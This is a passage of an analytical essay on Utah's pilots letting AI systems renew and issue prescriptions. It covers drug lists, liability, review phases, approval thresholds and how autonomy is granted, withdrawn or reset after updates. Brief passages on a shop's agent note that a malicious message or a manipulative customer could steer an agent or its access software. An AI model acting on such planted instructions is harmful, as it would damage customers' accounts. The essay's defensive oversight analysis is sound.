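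The office considered requiring patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but rejected the idea because it would exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a clinician by video, and ask those who decline both why.

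The memorandum defends this partly by comparison with existing practice. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients they have never met. It concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her. It also concedes that a full history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

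The office also argued, less convincingly, that the list already excluded the drugs for which recent test results matter most. But in the same memorandum it proposed laboratory tests for patients taking four drugs that were on the list.

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Ask about bleeding, strokes, new drugs and planned procedures before each refill; send any "yes" to a doctor; limit the first supply to 30 days; require current laboratory results, a visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that |
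| Methylprednisolone, prednisone | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a visit at day 60 and every three months |
| Chlorthalidone | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

These proposals divide the work much more finely than the nine headings do. They even divide a single drug, prednisone, by how the patient uses it. Someone who takes a low dose daily for arthritis might qualify for automatic renewal, but someone who finished a one-week course for a rash would not. The drug's name is the easiest thing for software to check, but it isn't enough to identify the decision.

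The memorandum leaves ticagrelor out of its bleeding rules, although the drug prevents clots in a similar way to clopidogrel and appears under the same heading. An organisation that writes special rules for individual items in a class has to check which other items share the same hazard, or the next incident may involve one it missed.

By October, the state had removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in one of the headache medicines. The slides for the board also mention stronger requirements on medical records and clearer procedures for certain drugs. Doctors who knew the drugs found these problems by reading the list. Finding them from renewal records would have taken far longer, because a rare bleed or heart-rhythm problem might not have appeared in the first thousand cases.

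The memorandum also dealt with liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and not applying the damages limit to renewals. The office's published answers now state that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

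Responsibility is less clear for the doctor whose name goes on the prescription. The state says in its published answers that licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged, but in the agreement the licensing division promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor for relying on the AI if the doctor's only role was to be the named prescriber. Patients could still sue, but a named doctor who faces no professional penalty has less reason to check how the system is performing. This matters most in phase three, when hardly anyone else is checking.

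### New pilots since August 2026

Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the office may decide to extend it up to twice, by 12 months each time. In the same month, Utah approved three more pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The new systems could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

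A first prescription is a different decision from a renewal, because no doctor has yet diagnosed the patient or seen how she responds to the drug. Utah made a separate contract for first prescriptions with another company, Nolla Health, and imposed tighter limits, rather than treating success with renewals as permission to prescribe. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), this pilot runs for 12 months from the day the company makes the system available to customers.

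Nolla's system may treat only mild acne in adults, and only with certain creams and gels. It must refuse or escalate severe cases, patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and people with other conditions that make treatment unsafe. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth, or hormone tablets. Most mistakes within those limits would leave someone with irritated skin or persistent spots.

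Two doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage. If each doctor independently caught 60% of unsafe prescriptions, 16% would get past both, compared with 40% for a single doctor. The company can apply to move to the next stage only when the AI and the doctors agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed none of its "hard stops" (conditions that must prevent a prescription) across hundreds of cases.

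These standards are clearer than those in Doctronic's original contract, but they need careful interpretation. If there is disagreement over 12 of 250 prescriptions, the AI passes with 95.2% agreement, but the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be nearly 8%. For hard stops, the strength of the evidence depends on how many patients trigger one. If only 15 of 300 do and the system catches all 15, the upper bound on its miss rate is 18%. The state can easily test fixed rules with invented patients instead of waiting for real ones, but such tests can't show how often real patients will give false answers about their age or a pregnancy.

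In the second stage, doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the fact. In the third, they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. A severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure at any stage pauses the autonomous part and returns every case to doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce has also brought in outside evaluators to examine decision logs and test the limits.

Each of these permissions covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, so Doctronic's record doesn't help Legion Health or August AI, which have similar refill pilots. This is sensible if the systems differ, and it prevents a weak product from benefiting from a good one's reputation. If two companies used the same underlying model, the state could learn something about one from the other's mistakes, particularly those in medical knowledge.

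Mello warned of scope creep, in which approving one use of AI quickly leads to many more than anyone first had in mind. Officials told the board that they had about 40 new proposals to assess. Doctronic's contract does not make those proposals easier to approve, but officials who have seen one pilot pass without a serious incident may read the next application less sceptically, as the studies of trust in automated gauges would suggest.

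### Limited access and earned autonomy

Utah combines two kinds of control that are easy to confuse. The drug list, the identity check and the ban on changing doses limit what the AI can do, however good its record. The review phases determine how much it may do alone within those limits. A company can impose fixed limits on the day it installs an agent, but deciding how much the agent may do alone requires evidence that takes time to collect.

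The shop could give its agent access only to the records of the customer whose complaint it is handling, and only until the complaint is settled. The agent then couldn't close another customer's account, even if a malicious message instructed it to. But it could still misread "pause my account" as a request to close the account, and its access would let it do so. Narrow access reduces the damage an error can do, but it doesn't make errors within the task less frequent.

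Software could automatically predict what access each task requires and grant only that, which would be narrower than a standing permission for a whole class. Suppose a typical complaint requires five permissions and the software correctly grants each one 98% of the time. About 10% of complaints would then stall for lack of a permission. Staff who got tired of unblocking them might give the agent access to everything, as some Claude Code users did.

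A fair test of such software would count the tasks it blocks as well as the harmful actions it prevents. The test should include customers who try to manipulate the software, because a system that sets access based on a customer's message may grant whatever a clever customer asks for. The shop could reduce this risk by basing access on its own policy and the type of request, and treating the message only as a description of the problem.

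A limit can also be wrong in ways that good performance doesn't reveal. Flecainide was on Doctronic's list, so a system that followed its rules perfectly would have renewed it. People who understand the work need to review the limits, separately from checking whether the AI stays within them.

### Promotion, demotion and updates

Other designs make different choices about what a grant covers and what can take it away.

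| Scheme | What a grant covers | Evidence for more autonomy | What reduces autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's renewals | At first the whole drug list, later one medication group | 250 filled prescriptions in the group, results on agreed measures and the state's approval | The state can demand a plan or end the pilot |
| Utah's newer care pilots | One product for a narrow set of conditions | At least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed hard stops | A severe event or failure returns every case to doctors |
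| Schachter's system for game studios | One agent in one category of work | Users' approvals | Users' rejections and lack of recent use |
| Feng and colleagues' certificate | A whole agent in a fixed configuration | Assessment by an outside body | A change to the model, prompts, tools or environment |

Schachter's system promotes an agent fastest, sometimes after twelve approvals, while Utah requires 250 prescriptions in a group. The difference is reasonable to the extent that a bad marketing email does less harm than a bad prescription. But Schachter's system also withdraws autonomy more gradually, by lowering an agent's standing in one category after each rejection. Doctronic's original contract has no step between asking the company for a plan and ending the whole pilot. If the AI began making mistakes with blood thinners, the natural response would be to return that group to phase one.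 The contract doesn't provide for this, but officials could arrange it by amending the safety plan in writing.

The newer pilots do provide for demotion, but only of the whole product. This hardly differs from demoting a decision class when the product treats only acne, but it would be a much bigger step for a product that renews 190 drugs. Demoting that product would be justified after a failure that could affect any drug, such as the system inventing patients' answers, but excessive if the rule for one drug had a wrong threshold.

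Doctronic's contract is weakest on updates. The company plans to use clinical outcomes to further train the AI and to regularly revise its guidelines and safety settings. The system that reaches phase three may therefore differ from the one doctors reviewed for its first 250 patients, but the contract doesn't require the company to restart the count or repeat any tests after an update. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' certificate would lapse after even a minor change to a prompt.

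Doctronic could take a middle course because it logs every decision point. It could retest each new version on settled cases, as the shop could, one drug group at a time. Retesting on old conversations would not show whether the new version asks patients different questions, so doctors would still have to review some live cases after a large update.

Doctronic's pilot is the most informative of the four schemes because it has real patients, published rules and critics with medical training. But the safety results the state had published by April came from a period when a doctor approved every prescription. They are evidence of how well the AI advises doctors, but much weaker evidence of what happens when no doctor reviews the prescription first.
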